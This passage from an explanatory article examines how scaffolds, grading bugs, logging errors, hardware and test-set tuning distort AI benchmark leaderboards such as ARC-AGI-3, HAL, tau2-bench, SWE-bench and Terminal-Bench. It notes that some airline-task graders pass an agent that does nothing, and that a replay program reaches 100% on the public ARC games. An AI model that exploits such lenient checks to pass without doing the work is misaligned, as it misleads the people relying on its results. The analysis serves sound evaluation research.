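If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25% on that level. ARC Prize stops the model after 50 actions, when finishing the level would earn only 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth five times as much as the first, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

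OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48%, partly because the baseline leaves out people who failed to complete a level.

The benchmark has three separate sets of games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and another 55 private games for its annual competition. When the benchmark came out, the best of four leading models scored 0.5% on the semi-private set.

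### How discarded reasoning held back GPT-5.6 Sol

ARC Prize now tests models with two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold lets a model carry forward any notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and to summarize conversations that grow too long (compaction).

The second scaffold followed a complaint from OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed much of the model's difficulty to two features of the official scaffold.

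Sol writes private reasoning before each reply, and the scaffold discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

The scaffold also used rolling truncation, deleting the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit. In one public game, the sixth level alone takes people about 50 actions, so a model could lose its record of how a level began before finishing it. The problem affects the later levels most, and those are worth the most points.

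OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, both of which it uses in its own products, and tested Sol on the public games. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI published only the combined effect, so readers cannot tell how much each setting contributed.

Sol's 38.3% and the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored do not show which model was better. Some readers compared them anyway, as *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* did in The Decoder. Opus 5's score, unlike Sol's, came from the semi-private games and the official scaffold. With that scaffold, Sol had scored 13.3% on one set of games and 7.8% on the other, so the choice of games affects the score as well.

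François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's argument about the settings. The Decoder reports that he objects to scaffolds built for the benchmark but not to general settings that all customers can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue," but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

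### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both scaffolds on the semi-private games. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
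| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The Provider Adapter gave a higher score at a lower cost at every effort level. The score gap ranged from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort. On games that Astra solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

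With the Standard scaffold, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as it did at low reasoning effort. A likely explanation is that without private reasoning, the model thinks in its visible reply, which the scaffold keeps. At low effort, it does some of that thinking privately, and the scaffold discards it. This supports OpenAI's diagnosis and suggests that the Standard score partly measures how well a model writes notes for itself.

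With the Provider Adapter, differences between effort levels are too small to mean much. ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration only once. The widely quoted 99.9% is the best of six such runs, and the run at maximum effort scored 98.6%.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes this error, including in the site's own launch coverage. With the Standard scaffold for both models, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which reduces Astra's lead from 92 points to a still large 55. Astra would probably still lead if both models had better memory, since Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's settings.

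Even the 55-point lead could be partly due to spending limits. ARC Prize's testing policy allows at most $10,000 per run, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than that. If the limit cut short any earlier model's games, that model's score would be too low for a fair comparison.

### Astra and Fable in November

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was the first model to reach 100% with the Provider Adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard scaffold, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier reported 79% for Fable, also ahead of Astra.

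ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable at 97.72% without naming the scaffold. This score probably comes from the Provider Adapter, because it is far above Fable's Standard score and the same column contains the Provider Adapter scores for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
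| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

If so, the order of Astra and Fable depends on the scaffold. With the Standard scaffold, Fable leads by 10.9 points, the equivalent of a full score on six of the 55 games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra leads by 2.3 points, or a little over one game. Both leads come from single runs, but Fable's is stronger evidence of a difference. Astra's lead is so small that one unlucky game could account for half of it or more, and the models score so close to the maximum that the test can hardly separate them.

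Comparing scores from different scaffolds doesn't show which model is stronger, because the choice of scaffolds can change which one comes out ahead. Astra leads by 19 points when its 100% is compared with Fable's 81.2%, but trails by 27 points when its 70.3% is compared with Fable's 97.7%.

The ARC Prize results page makes this mistake easy because it lists GPT-5.6's Standard score of 7.78% and GPT-6's Provider Adapter score of 99.95% in one unlabeled column. The foundation's own policy calls for a clear label on every result.

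### The case for each scaffold

ARC Prize originally allowed only a common minimal scaffold on its official leaderboard, mainly because people who design a scaffold can put their own understanding of the games into it. The score then reflects their intelligence as well as the model's. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from early testing, in which researchers built scaffolds while looking at three public games. On a variant of one game, a scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the scaffold.

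A common scaffold also makes it easier to attribute differences in score to the models, because every model receives the same information and has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The best models also still differ in their Standard scores, while their Provider Adapter scores barely differ.

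But giving every model the same scaffold disadvantages some more than others, just as a fixed look-back window does in forecasting. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. A test that removes this reasoning measures the models under conditions their users rarely encounter. Someone choosing a model for long tasks will usually care more about how it performs with the memory features they will use.

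The Duke scaffold is also weak evidence against the Provider Adapter, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of the games. Human testers did not have to forget their thoughts after every move. The Provider Adapter therefore seems the fairer condition for a comparison with people.

The drawback of the Provider Adapter is that it doesn't test all models under the same conditions. Each company designs its own memory features, and outsiders cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. A difference between two Provider Adapter scores may come from the models or from these features. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know which model reasons better, but not much of one for a customer who will use the model and its features together.

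The Standard scaffold does not completely isolate the model either. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that a company could be running its own tools behind the interface that testers use. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize also announced a new shared prompt that explicitly invites models to carry information forward. It did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, so their scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.

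Since September, ARC Prize's policy has been to report the two scaffolds separately because they "answer different evaluation questions." This is sensible because, in the formula for an observed gap, each scaffold defines its own agreed conditions and so its own true gap between two models.

### Opus 5 with Strands

Custom scaffolds can raise scores much more than memory settings alone. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for Claude Opus 5 and contrasts it with the model's official 30.16%. In this test, Strands, a software kit for building AI agents, kept a log of every move and let the model search the log, write programs and run them. The model wrote 734 scripts during the games.

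The two scores come from different games. Strands ran 25 games, the size of the public set, which is the only one open to outside developers. The 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) is a verified score, so it comes from the 55 semi-private games. The difference of almost 70 points therefore combines the effects of the scaffold and the change of games.

It is unclear whether the public or the semi-private games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are consistent with that, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder. Measuring the effect of Strands would require running Opus 5 on the same 25 games with the Standard scaffold.

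For GPT-5.6 Sol, such a comparison exists. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, introduced Schema, a scaffold that has the model write a program simulating each game, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. On the public games, Sol's scores were:

| Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
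| Schema | 95.4% |

The Schema team reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. This selection raises the score somewhat but probably doesn't explain most of an 82-point gain. A scaffold like Strands may well have helped Opus 5 by a similar amount.

These results do not show how Opus 5 or Sol would do with the same scaffolds on games their developers could not study in advance. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human moves, to demonstrate how little a high public score can mean. But specialized systems can also succeed on hidden games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition, which uses the fully private set, with a score of 72.56%.

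## Agent leaderboards reordered by errors in grading and logging

On ARC-AGI-3, the scaffold affected how much of its earlier work a model could use. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) traced a 13-point gap between two scaffolds on a customer-service benchmark to a difference in whether the evaluation code graded the agent's work at all. Liu also found errors in the published costs and action logs.

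### How a program grades an agent

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with the correct option. An agent works through a task in many steps and may take a route that the test's developers did not foresee, so the program usually checks the final result rather than the steps.

TAU-bench Airline has 50 tasks in which an agent handles flight reservations for a customer played by another language model. The grader is the code that decides whether the agent succeeded. When the conversation ends, it records the state of the airline's database. It then restores the original data, carries out a reference solution and checks whether the database ends up in the same state.

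This procedure can fail without an error message. The grader starts only when an episode (one attempt at a task) formally ends, and scaffolds end their episodes in different ways. If the grader never starts, the code stores a zero, which looks like a failed task. The reference solution also runs in the same environment as the agent, so its actions can appear in the agent's log.

Liu looked for such failures in two public leaderboards, HAL and τ²-bench, by recomputing scores and costs from files the maintainers had published, without running any agents.

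### Half of one agent's episodes had no grade

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes HAL, a leaderboard that covers nine benchmarks in areas such as coding, web navigation and customer service. Its common evaluation code is meant to make agents comparable in both accuracy and cost.

HAL ran nine models on the airline benchmark with each of two scaffolds. Tool-Calling was written for this benchmark, while the Generalist is HAL's own scaffold for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose agent is much worse at specialized work.

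An airline episode formally ends when the agent transfers the customer to a human employee or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often just sent a closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually did not reply with the stop signal, so the grader did not run. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

Liu replayed the agent's actions from the ungraded episodes and applied the benchmark's own rule to the result. The Generalist's accuracy over all its runs rose from 30% to 43%, and the overall gap between the two scaffolds closed to a tie. The results for each model were:

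| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

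The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, usually by 3 points or less. Its larger leads with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash offset this in the overall figure. The order changed only for Gemini. Each Generalist figure is based on 40 to 82 episodes, so even a 10-point difference for a single model could be due to chance.

Most of the gain comes from tasks whose reference solution reads the database without changing it. For example, if a customer asks for a refund that the airline's rules forbid, the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The grader passes an episode that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing could also pass.

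The regrade changed roughly 80 of the Generalist's 613 results from failures to passes. Of these, 23 were on tasks that required a change to the database. In all 23, the agent had made the required change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures. Accuracy on tasks that required a database change rose from 28% to 33%.

The other new passes are weaker evidence of skill, but counting them is still fair, because Tool-Calling's episodes passed under the same lenient rule.

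The regrade may be slightly too harsh. As a check, Liu also replayed episodes that HAL had graded. The two results matched for 84% of the Generalist's episodes, and nearly all the rest had passed under HAL's grader but failed on replay.

The comparison still can't isolate whether generality reduces accuracy, because the two complete scaffolds differ in other ways. They have different step limits, and Tool-Calling puts the airline's rules in the prompt, while the Generalist has to open a file to read them. HAL had already withdrawn a third scaffold, Few-Shot, in December 2025 because the examples it showed the model included tasks from the test set, according to the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page.

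### Doubled costs and actions the agent never took

HAL publishes the cost of each run so readers can see which agents perform best for their cost. In 70 of the 134 runs with logs, the published cost was exactly twice the actual cost.

The doubling came from how the software logs model calls. Some scaffolds call the model through a wrapper, an extra layer of software. The log then has one entry for the wrapper and another for the call inside it, and both list the same tokens. HAL's code added up all the entries. For one run with Claude Opus 4.1, the leaderboard showed a cost of $149.98 when the agent had spent $74.99. Both are believable prices for 50 airline tasks, so a reader could not spot the error from the total alone.

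Only some runs used a wrapper that caused double counting, so the error distorted cost comparisons between agents. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, HAL reported correct costs for all ten runs with one scaffold, but about twice the actual cost for most runs with the other two. This made the first scaffold look cheaper relative to the others than it was.

HAL also logged the grader's actions as the agent's. The airline environment keeps a list of every action, including those the grader takes when it runs the reference solution there, and HAL saved the whole list after grading. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of those, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct solution.

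These extra actions did not affect the accuracy scores, but they can mislead researchers who study the records or train new models on them. Deleting the end of each record would not always remove them. When the Generalist transferred a customer to a human employee, HAL added the agent's closing message after the grader had run, so the grader's actions are in the middle of the record.

### Regrading saved episodes with new code

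The developers of τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench, sometimes correct its grading code after agents have been tested. They provide a command that regrades saved episodes with the new code, which is much cheaper than running the agents again. Liu regraded saved episodes with several versions of the code and found that even a correct update can change the ranking.

One release fixed the grading of banking tasks. The developers announced the change and warned that old and new scores were not comparable. Regrading 17 submissions reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. No episode that Liu regraded went from a pass to a fail, and all the changes came from the grading code.

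An earlier release changed what counts as success in 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Its notes listed the changes but did not warn that they affected comparisons. Under the new criteria, 77 of 800 episodes in four older files got a different result. Models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.

The regrading command had a bug that affected the telecom tasks. Some of these tasks have a "solo" version, in which the agent works without a simulated customer and uses the customer's tools as well as its own. The command identified this version by checking for one specific agent name. Four files had a slightly different agent name, so the command rebuilt the test without the customer's tools. Actions that used those tools then failed, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. The command printed a warning for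 each failed action but still gave a final score. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which suggests that the name check caused the drop.

### What HAL corrected and four proposed checks

Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7, a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three, and by then the leaderboard had notes about them. According to the notes, some costs are too high by varying amounts, the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound, and users should remove the reference actions from the logs.

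As of November 3, HAL had not recalculated the costs, and its downloadable archives still contained the original records. Someone who had downloaded the archives earlier would not see the notes. The τ²-bench maintainers had not replied to Liu's report on regrading, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom bug was waiting for approval.

Liu proposes four checks that would have exposed these errors:

- Publish the share of episodes that the grader graded next to every score. "30% correct, 51% graded" would have made readers suspicious of the Generalist's result.
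- Calculate costs from the outermost log entries only, and publish the ratio of the total over all entries to this figure. A ratio of exactly two is a sign of double counting.
- Label every logged action as the work of the agent, the simulated customer or the grader.
- Give the version of the grading code and task data for every score. When somebody regrades old episodes, publish the changes for each task, and stop the program if too many replayed actions produce different results from before.

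The checks require little extra work because they use information the programs already have. However, they would not reveal a bad grading rule. Even if every episode were graded, an agent could still pass some airline tasks by doing nothing.

Liu expects similar errors on other agent leaderboards because many are built the same way, but the audit covered only two. Liu also concludes that leaderboards still work as rough guides, since none of these errors changes which generation of models comes out stronger. The errors matter for finer comparisons, such as which scaffold to use or which agent is worth its price.

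### Eight coding agents within 14 tasks

Even with correct grading, many agents score too close together to rank. SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents on 500 real problems from software projects. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the public results as of July 2026. The top two entries had each solved 396 problems and the next six at least 382, so the top eight were within 14 problems, or 2.8 percentage points, of each other.

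Because every agent attempts the same problems, researchers can use a paired comparison, which counts only the problems that one agent solved and the other did not. Problems that both solved or both failed do not help rank them. The top two agents had 378 solved problems and 86 failed problems in common. Each also solved 18 that the other did not, so the paired comparison is a tie.

McNemar's test is a sign test on the problems that only one of the two entries solved, and it treats each one as a coin toss. Neighboring entries in the top thirty typically differed on 61 problems, and the higher one typically led by one. To be significant at the 5% level, a split of 61 problems has to be at least 39 to 22, which is a lead of 17 problems, or 3.4 percentage points.

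None of the 29 pairs of neighbors in the top thirty differed significantly, which is unsurprising because neighbors are the closest entries. When Liu and colleagues compared all 435 pairs, 194 differed significantly, but only 41 did after correction for the number of tests. The ranking therefore contains some information, but much less than thirty separate places suggest. Grouping entries that the test could not distinguish from the best entry in their group gave three tiers, or two with the correction. Agents within a tier may still differ in how good they are.

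On a larger version of SWE-bench with 2,294 problems, 14 of 23 pairs of neighboring agents did differ significantly. Scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, and neighbors were typically 42 problems apart.

Removing the problems that all the leading agents solve would not help. It would spread out the scores, but those problems already have no effect on a paired comparison. Adding more problems of the same kind would be very expensive. If one agent leads another by 28 to 26 on the problems where they differ, and the same proportions hold on a larger test, the number of problems needed is

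1.96² × (28 + 26) ÷ (28 − 26)² × 500 ≈ 26,000

A better solution is to find problems on which the agents differ more consistently. If the lead on those 54 problems were about 11 instead of 2, roughly 900 problems would be enough.

McNemar's test also doesn't account for variation between runs, because each entry comes from a single run. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by three models with two scaffolds. Scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. If each run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, which is most of the gap between first and eighth place.

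The scaffold matters on this leaderboard too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 problems, a range of almost 30 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points across the top thirty entries. But this was not a controlled experiment, and scaffolds also change over time. Three submissions of the same scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 problems.

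### How memory limits changed Terminal-Bench scores

An agent's benchmark score can depend on the computer it works on. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, such as compiling a program. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that changing only the computing resources could shift a model's score on this benchmark by more than the few points that often separate the leaders.

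Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system at first stopped any task that exceeded this amount, even for a moment, while the official leaderboard allowed temporary excesses. Anthropic then ran the same model and scaffold under six settings, from this strict limit to no limit.

*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that tripling the strict resource limit reduced failures caused by the computing system from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate did not change significantly, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced these failures only a little more, to 0.5%, but raised the success rate by almost 4 points because agents could now use methods that needed a lot of memory. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict one.

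These methods could affect rankings because models approach tasks differently. In one task that requires fitting a statistical model to data, some models start by installing large software packages and run out of memory under a strict limit. A short program that needs no extra packages can also solve the task, so a strict limit favors models that try this first.

Anthropic found effects in the same direction for several of its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. It also did not measure whether any two models changed places in the ranking. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leads below 3 points unless the computing conditions are documented and matched.

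Following Anthropic's method, Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets resources high enough that they should not affect the results and allows eight hours for every task. Its version numbers now also address the regrading problem seen in τ²-bench. A change in the first number requires rerunning the agents, a change in the second requires regrading saved results, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid.

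Even in version 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or reached its output limit, and the developers had not switched on a longer output limit that might have helped.

Faulty tasks can change scores more than computing resources do without changing the ranking much. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958 (1 means an identical order), which corresponds to a typical move of one or two places. The defects seem to have affected most agents similarly, unlike HAL's missing grades.

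### Faster code on one machine, slower on another

Hardware matters even more when the benchmark measures speed. In some coding benchmarks, an agent has to make a program run faster, and the result is compared with a reference patch, an improvement made by the program's own developers. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 740 reference patches from three such benchmarks, three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had the same amount of memory and number of virtual processors, but their processors came from different generations and makers.

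| Benchmark | Tasks | Patch always faster than the original program | Patch always met the benchmark's own standard | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% |

SWE-Perf did badly because most of its patches barely changed the running time. Its measurements were less noisy than those of the other two benchmarks, but repeated measurements of one patch still typically varied by 1.4 percentage points. The median improvement was only 0.03%, so many patches were faster in some tests and slower in others.

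Requiring a patch to succeed in all 12 tests is strict, because one bad measurement fails it. The experiment tested reference patches, so it shows that many SWE-Perf tasks have an unreliable target, but not how often changing machines would reorder the agents.

Chen and colleagues found that the scoring rule affects the order. Eight models, all using the same scaffold, appear on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, and the two leaderboards rank 9 of the 28 pairs of models differently. GPT-5 is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. When both benchmarks used GSO's rule, which counts how often an agent at least matches the reference patch, the disagreements fell to 6. Those must come from the tasks or from noise.

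SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up on each task by the reference patch's and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, counting any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001. This gives very bad results a lot of weight. An agent that matched the reference patch on 497 tasks and got the minimum on one would score 498 ÷ (497 + 1,000), or 0.33, compared with 1 for matching it on all 498. For the eight models, the ten worst tasks made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator. Raising the minimum ratio to 0.5 changed the rank of six models, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first place to third.

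## When every model is tuned on the test set

A team that chooses its settings on the test set gets a score that is too high. If its rivals do the same, their scores are also too high, and the ranking may still be right. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to test this. The ranking barely changed when they tuned every model on the test set, but it often changed when they tuned only one model on it.

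### How the test set becomes a validation set

As in the earlier example of 20 tries, the highest of several test scores partly reflects luck that does not carry over to new data. Tuning on a separate validation set means that this luck inflates only the validation score, so the test score is right on average.

Tuning on the test set is common in image recognition and language processing, although textbooks forbid it. Organizers in these fields often keep the official test labels secret, so researchers who use ImageNet usually report results on its validation images. PyTorch's official training example scores the model on these images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. RoBERTa's developers similarly kept the version of their language model that did best on the labeled development set of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and reported its score on that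 same set.

### Five benchmarks and 30 settings per run

Fregonara and colleagues used CIFAR-10, three GLUE tasks and MNIST-1D, a small artificial dataset modeled on handwritten digits. In the GLUE tasks, a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

The team compared eight models on each benchmark, with 30 runs per model. In each run, they split the data afresh, trained the model with 30 randomly chosen settings, and measured the accuracy of all 30 versions on a validation set and on a test set of the same size. They then noted which version did best on each set. Their measure of inflation is:

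inflation = test accuracy of the version chosen on test data − test accuracy of the version chosen on validation data

Both versions come from the same 30, so the inflation cannot be negative. It is zero if the same version does best on both sets, which happened in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs.

The validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same data, so versions chosen on either should do equally well on new data, on average. The average inflation in test scores therefore reflects no real improvement. A check on 2,000 newly collected images supports this for CIFAR-10. Versions chosen on test data averaged 86.12% on the new images, and those chosen on validation data averaged 86.16%.

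The table gives averages over the eight models. The last two columns count the models that overtook at least one rival, relative to the ranking when every model was tuned on validation data.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Inflation, in points | Standard deviation between runs | Overtook a rival when tuned alone on test data | Overtook a rival when all were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5 | 0 |
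| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3 | 0 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

The smallest test set had the most inflation and the largest had the least, because luck affects scores more when there are few examples. For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the choice of 509 test examples alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 2 points. For a model with a true accuracy of 94% and 11,040 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.2 points.

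Of the 40 models, 18 overtook a rival when each was the only one tuned on the test set. This was enough to change the winner on RTE, MRPC and MNIST-1D. One MNIST-1D network would have risen from third place to first. When every model was tuned on the test set, only two overtook a rival, and the winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

### MobileBERT and ELECTRA-small

One of those two changes involved MobileBERT and ELECTRA-small, two small language models, on MRPC:

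| Data used for tuning | MobileBERT | ELECTRA-small | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data for both | 82.84% | 82.54% | MobileBERT by 0.30 |
| Test data for ELECTRA-small only | 82.84% | 84.12% | ELECTRA-small by 1.28 |
| Test data for MobileBERT only | 84.09% | 82.54% | MobileBERT by 1.55 |
| Test data for both | 84.09% | 84.12% | ELECTRA-small by 0.03 |

Tuning on the test set raised MobileBERT's score by 1.25 points and ELECTRA-small's by 1.58. Because both scores rose, most of the inflation cancels out in the gap between them. The remaining 0.33 points are just enough to reverse MobileBERT's original lead of 0.30. Neither ranking is well established, though, because each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points between runs. Even with 30 runs per model, the gap has a standard error of about 0.34 points.

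The inflation can also make weak models look closer to strong ones. On RTE, it was 2.81 points for the weakest model and 1.26 for the strongest, which reduced the gap between them from 14.6 to 13.0 points.

### How far the result extends

In 35 of the 40 cases, the average inflation was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. This comparison makes the inflation look less harmful than it is, because averaging over 30 runs makes the noise about five and a half times smaller but does not reduce the inflation, which always goes in the same direction.

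The rankings above are based on such averages, whereas a leaderboard often has only one run per model. Within single runs, tuning every model on test data instead of validation data changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models on average, depending on the benchmark. Repeating the experiment with new random splits, while still tuning on validation data, changed the order of 2.5 to 7.2 pairs. Chance therefore affected the ranking more than tuning every model on the test set did.

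The CIFAR-10 result adds little to this evidence. Most of the models' scores were too far apart for an inflation of 0.1 points to change their ranking, and even in the unfair comparison, only one model overtook another.

Random search is also a weak way to exploit a test set, because it ignores earlier results when picking the next setting. Models the team trained directly on the test examples got almost all of them right. Tuning on the test set closed at most a tenth of the gap to that upper limit. A search that uses earlier scores might close more of it.

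Thirty is also a small number of settings to try. The team repeated the experiment with 100 settings for one MNIST-1D network and again found that the inflation was small compared with the noise. But they also enlarged the test set to 10,000 examples, which reduces the role of luck, and testing only one network cannot show whether a ranking would change. They did not study regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a category, but they mention earlier work suggesting that overfitting may be worse there.

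### A decade of tuning on ImageNet

Real competitors search for longer than this and by less even amounts. Researchers had been reusing the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original procedures. (Fregonara and colleagues used the new CIFAR-10 images for their check.)

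Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. If later models had mostly adapted to the old images, their improvements would have shrunk on the new ones. The rankings also held, apart from swaps between closely ranked models. The top ImageNet model fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

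Recht and colleagues think accuracies fell mainly because the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, the models' accuracy on ImageNet returned almost exactly to its original level. This is good evidence that years of shared tuning did little damage to these two rankings. But both original test sets have at least 10,000 images, which limits how much a model can gain from a lucky setting.

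### One test-tuned model on the drug leaderboards

The evidence is less reassuring in drug research, where many datasets are small. Therapeutics Data Commons runs 22 leaderboards with public test data for predicting how a drug behaves in the body, such as how well it is absorbed and whether it is toxic. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) built two versions of their own model to see how much a team could gain by tuning on the test data.

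The researchers chose the molecular features and hyperparameters for one version using only training data, and for the other using the test data. They added groups of features one at a time, keeping those that helped, and then ran a Bayesian search, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. The version tuned on training data reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards, and the version tuned on test data did so on 10. On a liver injury task, tuning on the test data raised the ranking from 16th to 2nd and the ROC AUC from 0.860 to 0.942.

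This agrees with the unfair comparison by Fregonara and colleagues, which gave one model an advantage. It does not show what would happen to the leaderboards if every team tuned on the test data. The results suggest that a more adaptive search on small datasets can gain a lot, though the study did not separate the effect of the search method from that of dataset size.

The audit also found two models whose developer had tuned them partly on test data, apparently by accident. Before the hyperparameter search, the code randomly split the whole dataset again, so some test molecules ended up in the validation set. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected this, GradientBoost fell from first place to third on one leaderboard, and XGBoost from second to eighth on another.

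Tuning on test data probably does not explain every leader's success. MapLight, which uses the same fixed set of molecular features for every task, ranked in the top three on 17 leaderboards, compared with 10 for the deliberately test-tuned model. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026), a later study of the same 22 datasets, compares methods over ten ways of splitting the molecules, so its results depend less on any one test set.

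### The winner's curse in language-model benchmarks

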